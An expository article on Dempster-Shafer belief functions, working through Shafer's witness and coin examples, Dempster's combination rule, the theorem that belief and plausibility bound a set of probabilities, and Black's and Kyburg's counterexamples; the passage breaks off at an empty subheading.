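# Can Dempster-Shafer belief functions be read as interval probabilities?

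## Belief, plausibility and the question of intervals

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical method for turning evidence into degrees of belief when the evidence is too limited to support a probability for every possibility. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork in 1960s papers on what he called upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer reformulated his work in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In the 1980s, developers of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the time, adopted the theory. Machine learning researchers still use it, and *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) mentions classification and regression among its applications.

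The theory gives every proposition two numbers, a belief and a plausibility. Belief never exceeds plausibility, so the pair looks like the ends of an interval, and a reader who meets "belief 0.9, plausibility 1" will almost certainly take it to mean that the probability lies between 0.9 and 1. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, a 1992 reply to commentators, Shafer recalled that he had coined the name "belief function" for Dempster's lower probabilities so that people would not mistake them for bounds on probabilities. He added, with some disappointment, that many still made that mistake.

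### One witness

Shafer's standard example is a witness called Betty, who tells him that a tree fell on his car. In his experience, 90% of witnesses like Betty are reliable. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she is unreliable, her statement may still be true, but it is not evidence either way.

Shafer has chances for whether Betty is reliable (0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no), but none for whether a tree fell on the car. The theory transfers these chances from the first question to the second through a compatibility relation, which specifies the answers about the tree that remain possible under each hypothesis about Betty. If Betty is reliable, the only possible answer is "fell", so the weight 0.9 goes to "fell". If she is unreliable, both answers remain possible, so the weight 0.1 goes undivided to the pair.

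The belief in a proposition is the total weight that guarantees it, which is 0.9 for "the tree fell" and 0 for "the tree did not fall". The plausibility is the total weight that leaves the proposition possible, which is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for "fell" and 0.1 for "did not fall".

| Proposition | Weight placed exactly there | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree fell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The tree did not fall | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
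| It fell or it did not | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The zero for "did not fall" looks odd to anyone used to probability. A probability of 0.9 for "fell" would require a probability of 0.1 for "did not fall", and a probability of zero for "did not fall" would mean that the tree had certainly fallen. In the theory of belief functions, the zero means only that Betty's testimony gives no reason to believe that the car escaped, as Shafer (2016) explains in *Probability judgement*.

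### The definitions

A frame of discernment, or frame, is a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Denœux (2016), in *Representation of evidence*, stresses that somebody has to construct the frame from what they know. For example, a frame for a patient's illness might include only the diseases that medicine has described so far, and a doctor could enlarge it later. A proposition is a subset of the frame, so "flu or cold" is the set {flu, cold}.

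A mass function, m, assigns non-negative weights to the non-empty subsets of the frame, and the weights sum to 1. Denœux interprets m(A) as the probability that the evidence supports exactly A and nothing more specific. The weight on a set is not divided among its members, so a weight of 0.3 on {flu, cold} does not imply that flu has 0.15 of it.

Belief and plausibility are then sums of masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

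Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not-A)

The last equality holds because every set with mass either overlaps A or lies wholly inside not-A. In Betty's case, the plausibility of "did not fall" is 1 minus the belief in "fell", which is 0.1. If all the mass lies on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability distribution, so probability is a special case of the theory.

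A frame with only two answers limits what an example can show. *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* has a slightly larger example, a diagnostic system whose frame is {flu, cold, allergy} and whose masses are 0.5 on flu, 0.2 on allergy and 0.3 on the set {flu, cold}. Belief in "flu or cold" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Flu alone has belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.8, while cold has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. Allergy has belief and plausibility of 0.2, since no larger set that includes it has any mass.

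### An inequality in place of addition

Probabilities add. For any two events A and B, the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus that of B minus that of "A and B", the subtraction correcting for what the sum counts twice. Beliefs obey only half of this rule:

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

In the diagnostic example, belief in "flu or cold" is 0.8, whereas the separate beliefs in flu and in cold add up to 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the mass on {flu, cold}, which counts toward belief in the disjunction but not toward belief in either illness alone.

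The rule extends to more events. For three, the right-hand side adds the three single beliefs, subtracts the beliefs in the three pairwise intersections and adds back the belief in the triple intersection. For n events A₁, …, Aₙ the inequality is

Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) Bel(⋂ Aᵢ, i in I)

where the sum runs over every non-empty subset I of {1, …, n} and |I| is the number of events in I. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula from elementary probability with "equals" weakened to "at least". It holds for a simple reason. Take a set with mass that lies inside k of the events, where k is at least one. The alternating sum counts its mass k times, takes it away once for each pair of those events, adds it back for each triple, and so on, and the net count always comes out at exactly one. The left-hand side counts the same mass once too. But the left-hand side also counts masses on sets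 that fit inside the union without fitting inside any single event, and the right-hand side misses those altogether.

A function that satisfies the inequality for every n events is monotone of order n. Monotonicity of order n implies monotonicity of every lower order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes. Denœux states as a theorem that, on a finite frame, a function that gives 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole frame is a belief function if and only if it satisfies the inequality for every n. One can therefore define belief functions by the inequality without mentioning masses, as Fagin and Halpern (2013) do in *A new approach to updating beliefs*.

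The masses are still there for anyone who wants them back. The formula is

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) Bel(B), summed over all subsets B of A

where |A| is the number of answers in A. It works by peeling off from the belief in A whatever the smaller sets already account for. For {flu, cold} it gives 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3, the mass that went in. For the whole frame of three diseases it starts from 1, subtracts the beliefs in the three pairs (0.8, 0.7 and 0.2), and adds back the beliefs in the three single diseases (0.5, 0 and 0.2), which leaves 0, as it should. So mass, belief and plausibility are three ways of writing down the same information. The formula also makes a handy test. Feed it a function that breaks the inequality at some order and at least one "mass" comes out negative.

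### Sets of probabilities

The interval reading treats the intervals as describing a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing this set as a committee, with each distribution being one member's opinion. Most authors require the set to be closed, so that it includes its boundary, and convex, so that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The lower envelope of a credal set gives each event the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns it, and the upper envelope gives the largest.

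For Betty's testimony, the natural credal set contains every distribution that gives "fell" a probability between 0.9 and 1. Its lower envelope is 0.9 for "fell" and 0 for "did not fall", and its upper envelope is 1 for "fell" and 0.1 for "did not fall". The lower values are the beliefs in the table above, and the upper values are the plausibilities.

The diagnostic example can also be read as bounds. Allergy then has a probability of exactly 0.2, and flu and cold share the remaining 0.8, with at least 0.5 going to flu. The lower envelope of the distributions that meet these conditions equals the belief function, for pairs of diseases as well as for single ones. For instance, the lowest probability of "flu or allergy" is 0.7, the same as its belief.

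The interval reading takes Bel(A) and Pl(A) to be the lower and upper bounds on the probability of A. It gives the correct numbers in both cases, so it is easy to see why people accept it.

### Combining witnesses

Dempster's rule is the part of the theory that deals with more than one body of evidence. Given two mass functions on the same frame, it multiplies every mass in the first by every mass in the second and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets concerned. Some intersections may be empty, which means that the two pieces of evidence contradict each other on that combination. The rule discards those products and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again. For any non-empty A,

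m₁₂(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over pairs with B ∩ C = A] ÷ [1 − Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over pairs with B ∩ C = ∅]

Suppose a second witness, Sally, is also 90% reliable, and her reliability is independent of Betty's. Sally says that no tree fell. Her testimony puts mass 0.9 on "did not fall" and 0.1 on the whole frame, and combining it with Betty's gives four cases.

| Betty | Sally | Product | What remains possible | After rescaling |
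|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 0.81 | nothing | discarded |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.09 | fell | 9/19 |
| unreliable | reliable | 0.09 | did not fall | 9/19 |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.01 | either | 1/19 |

The two witnesses cannot both be reliable, so we discard the 0.81. The remaining products sum to 0.19, and dividing each by 0.19 gives the last column. Belief in "fell" is now 9/19, about 0.47, and its plausibility is 10/19, about 0.53. "Did not fall" has the same belief and plausibility. Two good witnesses who contradict each other therefore support both answers equally, with 18/19 of the belief still committed to one answer or the other and only 1/19 on the whole frame.

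If Sally had agreed with Betty, none of the products would have been discarded. Belief in "fell" would be 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99, the chance that at least one of them is reliable, and the remaining 0.01 would stay on the frame.

Rescaling matters most when the sources conflict and one is much better than the other. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a 1985 workshop, Shafer (2013) gives an example in which Fred, who is truthful 80% of the time, says the streets are slippery, while a thermometer that is 99% likely to be working shows a temperature at which ice could not form in traffic. The case in which both are right has an initial weight of 0.792, but the contradiction rules it out. The remaining cases have a total weight of 0.208, nearly all from the case where Fred is careless and the thermometer works. After rescaling, belief in slippery streets is 0.04,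 down from 0.8 on Fred's word alone, and belief in the opposite is 0.95.

### Ignorance

Belief functions first attract many people by the way they represent complete ignorance. The whole mass of 1 goes to the frame as a whole, so every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible has belief 0 and plausibility 1. Read as probability bounds, these values form the widest possible interval, and the corresponding credal set contains every distribution on the frame.

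Orthodox probability has no state of total ignorance. The usual substitute is the uniform distribution, which gives "fell" and "did not fall" a probability of 0.5 each. A coin known to be fair gets the same probabilities, so the distribution does not distinguish total ignorance about the tree from detailed knowledge of the coin. The uniform distribution also depends on how finely the frame is divided. If "fell" is split into "fell and broke the windscreen" and "fell and did not break it", equal shares give the tree a probability of 2/3 of having fallen, though nobody has learned anything. With all the mass on the frame, the belief and plausibility of "fell" are 0 and 1 both before and after the split.

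Total ignorance and the uniform distribution also give different results when combined with evidence. Combining total ignorance with Betty's testimony by Dempster's rule leaves the testimony unchanged, with belief 0.9 and plausibility 1 for "fell". Combining the uniform distribution with her testimony gives products of 0.5 for "fell" and 0.05 for "did not fall". The remaining 0.45 is contradictory, so the rule discards it and rescales the other two values to 10/11 and 1/11. Belief and plausibility for "fell" are now both about 0.91, and the extra precision comes from the 0.5 assumed at the start.

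### Five claims in one

Authors who know the mathematics equally well describe belief and plausibility in incompatible ways. Fagin and Halpern introduce Bel(A) as a lower bound on the likelihood of A. In *Statistical inference with belief functions*, Cuzzolin (2026) calls belief functions mathematically equivalent to lower envelopes of sets of probabilities. Denœux describes the same credal sets but concludes that the theory of belief functions "is not a theory of imprecise probabilities". In *Belief in Belief Functions*, Laskey (2013, from a 1987 workshop) says that readings of belief as a lower bound on probability are "easily shown to be incorrect". Smets (2000) blames most of the confusion in the literature on the use of the name Dempster-Shafer theory for several different models that use the same mathematical object.

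Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because "belief functions are interval probabilities" can mean any of the following.

1. Every belief function gives the bounds of some credal set. Whatever the masses, there is a set of distributions whose lower envelope is Bel and whose upper envelope is Pl.
2. Every credal set gives a belief function. Start from any set of distributions, write down the lowest probability of each event, and the result satisfies the inequality for every n.
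3. The bounds fix the credal set. Anyone who knows the lowest and highest probability of every event knows which distributions are in the set.
4. The rules for learning and combining respect the bounds. When new evidence arrives, Dempster's rule gives the same numbers as revising each distribution in the set by ordinary probability theory and then taking the new lower and upper bounds.
5. Bel(A) bounds a real probability of A. There is such a thing as the probability that a tree fell on the car, and it is at least 0.9.

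Claim 1 is a theorem that Dempster already knew, and no one in the dispute denies it. It is weaker than Cuzzolin's word "equivalent" suggests, because it gives a credal set for every belief function but not a belief function for every credal set.

Betty's testimony makes the interval reading seem natural, but it cannot settle claims 2 and 3, because neither can fail on a frame with only two answers. A closed convex set of distributions over "fell" and "did not fall" is just an interval of probabilities for "fell", so its two ends determine it completely. They also always yield a legitimate mass function: the lower end is the mass on "fell", 1 minus the upper end is the mass on "did not fall", and the length of the interval is the mass on the whole frame.

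In *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, a paper from the same 1987 workshop as Laskey's, Black (2013) accepts that every belief function determines a convex set of probabilities but argues against claims 2, 3 and 4. His examples, mostly involving coins, include pairs of tosses whose probabilities no belief function can express and different experiments that produce identical beliefs and plausibilities. He also finds that Dempster's rule can give strange answers when two sources draw on similar evidence.

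Laskey rejects claim 5. Her argument concerns what the 0.9 is a probability of, so it does not depend on whether Black is right about sets of distributions. Shafer also rejects claim 5, but for a reason that Laskey, who argues as a Bayesian, would not give. He holds that in a case like Betty's there is no probability that the tree has fallen, so the 0.9 cannot be a bound on it.

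## Why every belief function gives the bounds of a set of probabilities

The interval reading rests on the theorem that every belief function gives the bounds of some set of probability distributions. One such set contains every distribution that results from dividing the mass on each set of outcomes among its members.

### Moving probability from one question to another

The idea goes back to Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), reprinted in Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007). Dempster starts with a space X whose probabilities we know, a space S whose probabilities we want, and a mapping from each point of X to a set of points in S. In Betty's case, X is {reliable, unreliable} and the mapping is the compatibility relation.

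The upper probability of an event T in S is the probability of the points in X whose sets overlap T, which Dempster describes as the largest amount of probability that can move from X to T. The lower probability is the probability of the points whose sets are non-empty and lie wholly inside T, which is the least that must move there. Dempster divides both by the probability of the points with non-empty sets, because a point that corresponds to nothing in S cannot be the true one.

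*On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1977) gives an example with two fair coins, one new and one badly worn. An observer tosses both and counts the heads. She always reads the new coin correctly but may misread the worn one. If the new coin lands heads, she counts one or two heads, depending on how she reads the worn coin. If it lands tails, she counts none or one. So there is a mass of 0.5 on {1, 2} and 0.5 on {0, 1}, and the example does not specify how often she misreads.

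The four most extreme ways to divide these masses correspond to four simple habits of reading the worn coin. The table gives the resulting probabilities for her count.

| She sees the worn coin as | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the opposite of the new coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
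| the same as the new coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Belief** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Plausibility** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the smallest of the four probabilities is the belief and the largest is the plausibility. Less extreme habits give probabilities between these two. An observer who never misreads splits both masses evenly, which gives the familiar 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for no heads, one head and two heads.

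No single row reaches all the lower bounds, because the beliefs in 0, 1 and 2 are all zero and a probability distribution can't give zero to every possible count. Each bound is still reached by some distribution in the set.

### The proof

The same argument works for any mass function. Suppose we divide the mass on each set among its members in any way and call the resulting distribution P. For any event A, all the mass on sets inside A goes to members of A, so P(A) is at least Bel(A). None of the mass on sets that do not overlap A goes to members of A, so P(A) is at most Pl(A).

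We still need to show that P(A) can equal each bound. To reach the lower bound, we divide the masses so that the whole mass of every set with a member outside A goes to a member outside A. Then A receives mass only from the sets that lie entirely inside it, so P(A) = Bel(A). To reach the upper bound, we divide the masses so that the whole mass of every set that overlaps A goes to a member of A, which gives P(A) = Pl(A).

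Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, gives the proof in almost this form. He picks one member from each non-empty set B and gives it all of m(B), so that the probability of an answer θ is

p(θ) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B whose chosen member is θ

and then varies the choices. This produces only finitely many distributions, such as the four in the table, but they are enough to reach every bound.

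In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* (1987), the philosopher Henry Kyburg proves the theorem for a closed convex set, which contains all the distributions that lie between Bel and Pl for every event. To show that there is at least one, he lists the answers in a fixed order and gives the mass of each set of answers to its earliest member. He then asserts, without constructing it, that some distribution reaches the lower bound for any given event A. The same method constructs one if the answers outside A are listed first, because every set not contained in A then gives its mass to an answer outside A, and A receives exactly Bel(A).

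Kyburg's set and the set of all possible divisions are the same. We can show this by treating the masses as supplies and the probabilities in P as demands, where each set's mass can go only to its own members. By a standard result about flows, the supplies can meet the demands if and only if, for every event A, the supply that can go only to members of A is no greater than the demand in A. That supply is Bel(A), so the condition is that Bel(A) ≤ P(A) for every A. The upper bounds follow from the lower ones, as Fagin and Halpern point out, because P(A) = 1 − P(not-A) ≤ 1 − Bel(not-A) = Pl(A).

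In the coin example, no habit of misreading could produce probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the three counts. Those probabilities would give "1 or 2" a total of only 0.4. But the new coin lands heads half the time, and the count is then always 1 or 2, so the total must be at least 0.5.

Suppes and Zanotti also state two theorems which together show that the lower probabilities generated by Dempster's construction are exactly the functions that are monotone of every order, which they call capacities of infinite order. The theorem about bounds therefore holds whether one defines a belief function by masses, by Dempster's mapping or by the inequality.

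### Events without a probability

Fagin and Halpern give a second route from probability to belief functions, which starts from events that have no assigned probability. In standard probability theory, a probability function need not assign a probability to every subset of the possible outcomes, and the subsets that have one are called measurable. For any other subset A, the inner measure is the largest probability of a measurable set inside A, and the outer measure is the smallest probability of a measurable set that contains A.

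Fagin and Halpern describe an agent who first picks one of several non-overlapping blocks of outcomes, with known probabilities, and then picks an outcome within that block in some unknown way. The inner measure of an event is the total probability of the blocks inside it, and the outer measure is the total probability of the blocks that overlap it. If each block's probability is its mass, the inner measure is the event's belief and the outer measure is its plausibility.

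This also covers mass functions whose sets overlap, such as {0, 1} and {1, 2} in the coin example, which share the count 1, if we describe the outcomes more fully. Recording the face of the new coin along with the count gives four outcomes: (heads, 1), (heads, 2), (tails, 0) and (tails, 1). The two heads outcomes form one block and the two tails outcomes another, each with probability 0.5. "The count is 1" contains one of the two outcomes in each block, so it overlaps both blocks but contains neither. Its inner measure is therefore 0 and its outer measure is 1, the same as its belief and plausibility.

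The same step works for every mass function. It replaces each answer x with the pairs (B, x), where B is a set that has mass and contains x. The pairs with the same B form a block with probability m(B). This block lies inside the event A exactly when B is a subset of A, so the inner measure of A is Bel(A).

This route needs weaker assumptions than the first, requiring only that some events have probabilities and others do not. If we also assume that the other events have probabilities we don't know, the inner measure becomes a lower bound on those probabilities, but its value stays the same. This further assumption is always consistent, because the known probabilities can be extended to the remaining events, and the possible extensions give the credal set again.

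### How lower probabilities became beliefs

Dempster started from a problem in statistics. R. A. Fisher had tried to derive probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without using prior probabilities, and in 1957 he suggested that with discontinuous data the conclusions might have to be intervals. Shafer's memoir *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) recounts how Dempster developed this idea in the 1960s. Dempster wrote throughout of upper and lower probabilities, and in one paper he interpreted them as "bounds on degrees of knowledge".

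In his doctoral dissertation, submitted in 1973, Shafer renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". He wanted to keep the word "probability" for objective chances and to build a separate theory of subjective judgement around the word "belief". The new vocabulary first appeared in print in his 1976 book. Shafer acknowledged in 1992 that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already used "belief function" for an ordinary Bayesian probability. Jeff Barnett, an artificial intelligence researcher, introduced the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" in a 1981 conference paper.

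Shafer has given two slightly different motives for the change. In the memoir he said he wanted to reserve "probability" for chance, while in 1992 he said he had meant to stop people from reading belief functions as bounds. The two motives are compatible, but both are recollections from long after the event.

The 1992 remark was a reply to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on Bayesian networks. Pearl had written that people first interpreted belief functions as lower and upper probabilities from a special family of distributions. Shafer found this disconcerting, given why he had chosen the name "belief function". Both are partly right about the history. Dempster called the numbers upper and lower probabilities and knew that they were the bounds of a set of distributions. But he defined them through a mapping from X to S, without mentioning any such set, and Shafer later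 introduced the term "belief function". Fagin and Halpern use "lower envelope" for the minimum over a set of distributions because Dempster's technical "lower probability" is related to it but not equivalent.

### Those who kept the interval reading

Many people who knew Shafer's view continued to treat belief and plausibility as bounds. Kyburg did so because a sample does not reveal the exact proportion of a population that has some property, but can justify high confidence that the proportion lies within certain limits. He thought that a reasoning system should reflect this limitation, and that convex sets of distributions were the natural way to do so. By the theorem, every mass function defines such a set, so he treated Shafer's representation as a special case.

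His illustration is an urn of iron balls, each black or white and either magnetised or not. Our information about them comes from extensive sampling or from the manufacturer. Single kinds of ball have 0.7 of the total mass between them, and three pairs of kinds have 0.1 each. The belief and plausibility of each kind are then lower and upper limits on its frequency in the urn. For instance, one kind makes up between 20% and 40% of the balls, and another exactly 10%. Because each kind certainly has a true proportion here, the two numbers are hard to interpret as anything but bounds on it.

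Kyburg also denied that mass functions save any work. Three yes-or-no propositions have eight possible combinations, so an ordinary probability distribution needs seven numbers. A mass function may place weight on any of the 255 non-empty sets of combinations and so may need 254. He also said that one could use the corresponding set of distributions to recover assumptions about how propositions depend on one another, which some people had hoped the theory would let them avoid.

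The theorem also implies that buying bets at prices set by a belief function never guarantees a loss. Suppose the observer's friend will pay Bel(A) for a ticket that is worth 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. In the coin example, he would pay 0.5 for a ticket on "0 or 1" and 0.5 for one on "1 or 2". The pair costs him 1 and pays 1 or 2, depending on the count. No set of tickets bought at these prices is certain to lose money, because under any distribution in the credal set, each ticket's expected value is at least its price. Smith and Williams, two of the writers on lower probabilities whom Shafer discusses, had shown that buying prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are the lower bounds of some set of distributions.

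Enrique Ruspini, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat worked in a group at SRI, a California research institute, that applied the theory to practical problems. In 1992 they still held that degrees of belief were bounds on probabilities. Shafer traces his disagreement with them to the compatibility relation. They make it part of the probability model, whereas he thinks it normally holds only for the case at hand. For example, Betty is reliable with some frequency across many occasions, but "reliable" is linked to "a tree fell on the car" only on the occasion when she says so.

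Fagin and Halpern use the interval reading only for some purposes. They distinguish two ways of relating belief functions to probability, which treat belief either as a generalised probability or as a representation of evidence. To revise beliefs on learning that an event has occurred, they treat belief as a generalised probability, and their method starts from the envelope theorem.

### Shafer's case for a separate theory

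Shafer disputed what people inferred from the theorem, never the theorem itself. He was already presenting belief functions as a theory of their own in the 1970s. His *Two Theories of Probability*, a paper for a 1978 meeting, gives them a different origin, in the non-additive probabilities of the eighteenth-century writers James Bernoulli and J. H. Lambert. In 1981 he asked whether the theorem made the theory of lower probabilities more general than his own, and answered "Certainly not".

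Shafer's argument concerns what a degree of belief means. He holds that we put a number on the strength of evidence by comparing it with a canonical example, a stylised story in which the chances are known. Different theories use different stories, so the same number can mean different things. In the story for lower probabilities, chance produces the true answer, and we know only that the law of chance belongs to a certain set. In Shafer's story for belief functions, chance affects the meaning of a message.

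Suppose a woman has no children, one child or two. She tosses a fair coin to choose between two codes, encodes a true message about the number and sends it to us. We know both codes but not which one she used. The message reads "one or two" when decoded with the first code and "none or one" when decoded with the second. The masses are 0.5 on {1, 2} and 0.5 on {0, 1}, so every belief and plausibility is the same as for the misread coin.

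The situations differ, however, in whether the 0.5 bounds a frequency. The observer's count comes from a toss, so if her habits are steady, the proportion of tosses on which she counts two heads will settle somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The number of children does not come from a toss, and repeating the experiment would not create a frequency for the 0.5 to bound, because a new choice of code would generally produce a different encoded message and therefore a different belief function.

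Shafer used this contrast to separate his theory from those of three writers on lower probabilities. I. J. Good imagined a probability distribution hidden in a black box and treated judgements such as "A is more probable than B" as constraints on it. Shafer objected that Good deliberately left open what kind of distribution was in the box, and that nobody can make even a rough judgement about a distribution without knowing what it is a distribution of. C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams interpreted lower probabilities as betting rates. Shafer agreed that a belief function and an equal lower probability lead to the same bets, but a different long-run policy justifies the bets in each case. He also knew of no betting scheme in which avoiding a sure loss would lead only to belief functions and not to a wider class of functions.

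The theories also break judgements into parts differently. Someone who follows Good answers a series of questions, each from all the evidence at once, whereas someone who uses belief functions divides the evidence into unrelated items, assesses each separately and combines the results by Dempster's rule. In the memoir, Shafer accepts that one can build a theory of probability judgement on lower bounds. He credits Williams with developing such a theory, which Walley later took much further and called imprecise probabilities, but he maintains that it differs from his own.

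This answers anyone who thinks the theorem alone settles what a belief means. It is less effective against Kyburg, whose urn has actual proportions, and Shafer conceded in 1981 that lower probabilities might sometimes give the more useful analysis. The theorem holds for the urn, the misread coin and the coded message alike because it is an equality between two functions, regardless of where the numbers came from. It also doesn't determine how the numbers should change with new evidence. Kyburg proved that conditioning by Dempster's rule never gives wider intervals than conditioning every distribution in the set, and sometimes gives narrower ones. Finally, the theorem takes the masses as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the lower bounds of any given set of distributions will form a belief function.

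## Probability intervals that no belief function can express

Two biased coins can produce probability bounds that are not a belief function. Black compares two experiments. In the two-coin experiment, someone flips two different coins once each. Each coin's chance of heads is between 0.5 and 1, the two chances may differ, and the flips are independent. In the one-coin experiment, someone flips one such coin twice. Both experiments have four possible outcomes, HH, HT, TH and TT, where HT means heads then tails.

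An event's lowest probability is its probability under the chances of heads that make it least likely. HH is least likely, at 0.25, when the coins are fair. Any event that excludes HH can have probability 0, because the coins might always land heads. The experiments differ in how probable outcomes such as TH can be. With two coins, the probability of TH can reach 0.5, when the first coin is fair and the second always lands heads. With one coin whose chance of heads is θ, the probability of TH is θ(1 − θ), which never exceeds 0.25. So the lowest probability of "anything but TH" is 0.5 with two coins and 0.75 with one.

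The table gives the lowest probability of every event, along with the mass recovered from these values.

| Event | In words | Lowest probability, two coins | Mass, two coins | Lowest probability, one coin | Mass, one coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | both heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HH, HT | first flip heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HH, TH | second flip heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
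| HH, TT | the flips agree | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| HH, HT, TH | at least one head | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| HH, HT, TT | anything but TH | 0.5 | **−0.25** | 0.75 | 0 |
| HH, TH, TT | anything but HT | 0.5 | **−0.25** | 0.75 | 0 |
| all four | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| any event without HH | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two coins, matching the bounds would require two negative masses. One of them is for "anything but TH", which has a lowest probability of 0.5. Three sets inside it (HH alone, "first flip heads" and "the flips agree") have masses of 0.25 each, which add up to 0.75, so the whole event would need a mass of −0.25. Belief functions cannot have negative masses, so none has these bounds.

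The inequality for two events fails at the same place. Take "first flip heads" and "the flips agree". Together they cover everything but TH, and they overlap in HH, so a belief function would have to satisfy

0.5 ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75

which is false.

Black notes that the same problem arises when both chances lie in any interval smaller than the full range from 0 to 1. If the interval runs from a to b and a is at least 0.5, the left-hand side falls short by (1 − a)(b − a). For coins with chances between 0.6 and 0.7, the shortfall is 0.04. The problem disappears if we know a shared chance exactly, or if we know nothing about either coin and so assign all the mass to the frame.

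A belief function can express the probability intervals from the one-coin experiment. Its masses are 0.25 on HH and 0.25 on each of the three pairs that contain HH, which sum to 1.

### Where the bounds come from

The two experiments differ in whether a single distribution can reach several lower bounds at once. Suppose some distribution P in a credal set gives both "A or B" and "A and B" their lowest probabilities. We know that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Since P(A or B) and P(A and B) equal their lower bounds, while P(A) and P(B) are at least as large as theirs, the lower bounds satisfy the inequality for A and B.

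In the two-coin experiment, HH has its lowest probability only when both coins are fair, and "anything but TH" has its lowest only when the second coin always lands heads, so no single distribution gives both events their lowest probabilities. In the one-coin experiment, a fair coin gives every event that contains HH its lowest probability, and a coin that always lands heads does the same for every other event.

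Kyburg gives an example with the same weakness, which the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld suggested to him. Someone either tosses a fair coin twice or draws a coin from a bag and tosses that one twice. In the bag, 40% of the coins have two heads and 60% have two tails. We do not know how often the person uses the bag.

Let A be "the first toss lands heads" and B "the second toss lands tails".

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) |
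|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Coin from the bag | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Lowest probability** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

For a belief function, the lowest value of "A or B" would have to be at least 0.4 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.9, but it is 0.75. The inequality can fail because the lowest values of "A or B" and "A and B" come from different rows. Kyburg observes that the recovered masses are negative on every set of three outcomes. Each of these four masses is −0.15, which equals 0.75 − 0.9.

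### Does the condition hide an assumption of independence?

Black wondered which credal sets can be expressed by belief functions. He suggested that the inequality "may be related to tacit independence and identical distribution assumptions". Flips are identically distributed when they all have the same chance of heads. The flips are independent in both of his experiments, but they are identically distributed only in the one-coin experiment, which is also the only one of the two that gives a belief function.

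For two flips, the suggestion holds more generally than Black's single example shows. Calculating the masses for a general interval shows that two independent flips of the same coin always give a belief function, whatever range the chance of heads lies in.

The pattern fails with a third flip. Suppose one coin, whose chance of heads θ is between 0.5 and 1, is flipped three times. The lowest probability that all three flips agree is 0.25, and the lowest probability of an odd number of heads is 0.5. Both events happen together only when all three flips land heads, which has a lowest probability of 0.125. At least one of them happens unless there are exactly two heads. The probability of exactly two heads is 3θ²(1 − θ), which peaks at 4/9 when θ is 2/3, so the lowest probability that at least one of the events happens is 5/9, about 0.56. The inequality requires at least 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.125 =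 0.625, so the bounds are not a belief function, even though the flips are independent and identically distributed.

A belief function does not require independence either. Another of Black's experiments mixes, in unknown proportions, two flips of a fair coin with two flips of a two-headed coin. The flips depend on each other, but the bounds are the same as in the one-coin experiment. Kyburg's example is also a mixture with dependent tosses, and its bounds are not a belief function. Knowing whether the tosses are independent is therefore not enough to tell whether the bounds are a belief function.

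Destercke shows in *Independence and 2-monotonicity* that a joint model built by assuming independence between variables usually violates the inequality for two events, even if the separate model of each variable satisfies it. This happens with Black's two coins, although each coin alone has a belief function, with mass 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on {heads, tails}. Independence is also less definite for sets of probabilities than for single distributions. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguish several definitions that suit different situations. Black's version lets each coin have any chance in its range and multiplies the chances, but other definitions admit more distributions.

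### Three events, each with probability at most one half

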